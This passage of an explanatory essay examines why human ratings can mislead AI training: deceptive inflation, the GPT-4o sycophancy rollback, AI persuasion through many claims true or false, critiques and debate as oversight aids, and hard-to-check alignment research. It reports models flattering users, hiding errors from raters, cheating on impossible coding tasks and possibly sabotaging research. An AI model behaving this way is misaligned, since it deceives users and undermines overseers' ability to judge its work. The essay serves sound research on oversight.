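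They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training on the ratings favours behaviour that isn't truly the best, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not fix the problem.

One could correct for the problem by inferring what the rater wants from their choices. This requires knowing how likely the rater thinks each possible explanation is for everything they might see, such as the 20% in the first example. These beliefs differ from person to person, and for a complicated task nobody has a definite belief about every possible sequence of events.

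Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer what the rater values. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. We can therefore infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the rater's choices, not whether the rater minds if the assistant was ready to hide an error. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulations with an artificial rater. Standard training failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the choices leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. In practice, it may be easier to let raters see everything for a sample of the work, though this costs more.

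### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

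The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. The company thinks the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

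OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and learned from newer data, so this case is weaker evidence against user feedback than many people suppose. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the update did well on its general tests. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. But a trial that measures what users like can't reveal that a model has learned to please them too much. The mushroom club has the same problem when it tests the colour rule against its own labels. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with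 users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The people who noticed the problem before release were experienced testers whom OpenAI had asked to judge the model's behaviour as a whole. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that an answer was pleasant to read, but it may take weeks to become clear whether the advice was good. OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and expert testing, and will block a release over problems such as sycophancy even when the measurements look good.

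### Models that out-argue experts

A rater who doesn't know the answer has to judge the argument instead, and language models have become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

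The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the humans did. In a separate test with real money, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give to Save the Children.

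The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

The number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and this association was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

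If raters are equally poor at spotting false claims, a reward based on their approval will favour answers with many claims, true or not. Such answers resemble the invented statistics in the reading experiment. The effect on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this hardly helps because raters usually judge an answer right after reading it.

However, the participants were discussing policies, which are partly matters of opinion, and unlike raters, they weren't paid to find mistakes. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a developer wouldn't normally do. A trained rater with a search engine should do better than the participants did. The tie at human length suggests that shorter answers might make raters harder to mislead, though the study didn't test this.

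### Critiques and debate

A developer can also help the rater rather than replace them, for example by having a second model write a critique of the answer. Checking a claim that line 40 of a long program divides by zero is easier than finding the bug unaided. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write such critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

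If the critic also learns from human approval, it may learn to write convincing criticisms instead of correct ones. DeepSeek had another model check its proof grader's criticisms to guard against a related problem, but experts can settle disputes in mathematics. Wen and colleagues also complain that most studies of such assistance don't test it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

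In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who wins. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QuALITY, with judges who couldn't read the passage and debaters who could quote from it. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the reverse, presumably because their judges had no persuasive opponent to point out errors.

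Debate does not always help judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people wrote arguments and rebuttals about the same kind of passage, and judges did about as well without them. Reading questions also suit debate because a short quotation can often settle them, unlike the question of whether an unfamiliar scientific theory is right.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find it, even though both know the conclusion is doubtful. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose rules under which an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in estimating the individual steps don't change the conclusion much, and it doesn't show how well real people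 would judge such a debate.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A rater who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Huang and colleagues describe work in which splitting competition-level programs into smaller functions made them more efficient to solve. The programming experiment also supports this idea, since evaluators found mistakes more easily in the original model's code, which had more separate functions. Step-by-step marking of mathematical solutions also worked well because people can check a line of algebra.

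In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human approval is unreliable for some kinds of research. They examine the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Under this plan, each generation of AI would help establish that the next is safe. The work includes what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned about a large, real model from an experiment on a small, artificial one.

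Splitting up a task that people cannot check can leave parts that are just as hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the task still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

Combining the parts into an overall judgment is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. A reviewer could check every paper competently and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory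 way to handle such correlations.

Errors in AI-written research will probably be harder to find than those in human research, even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and the copies can produce more papers than anyone has time to read.

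Science has often recovered from shared mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but eventually gave up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on later experiments in the same way, because a mistake might not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

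This is an argument, not an experimental result. They cite evidence that current models cut corners, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. But somebody noticed those attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many errors go unnoticed. The argument is strongest for judgments that no test can settle soon. If a later experiment can safely reveal the answer, reviewers can learn which kinds of mistake they miss.

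Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring undetected errors on problems whose answers someone already knows. Non-experts could judge work that experts can check, or AI systems could continue research projects whose results appeared after their training data ended. In another test, one team would use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would search for them with AI help. The errors the second team missed would show which kinds get past each method of review.
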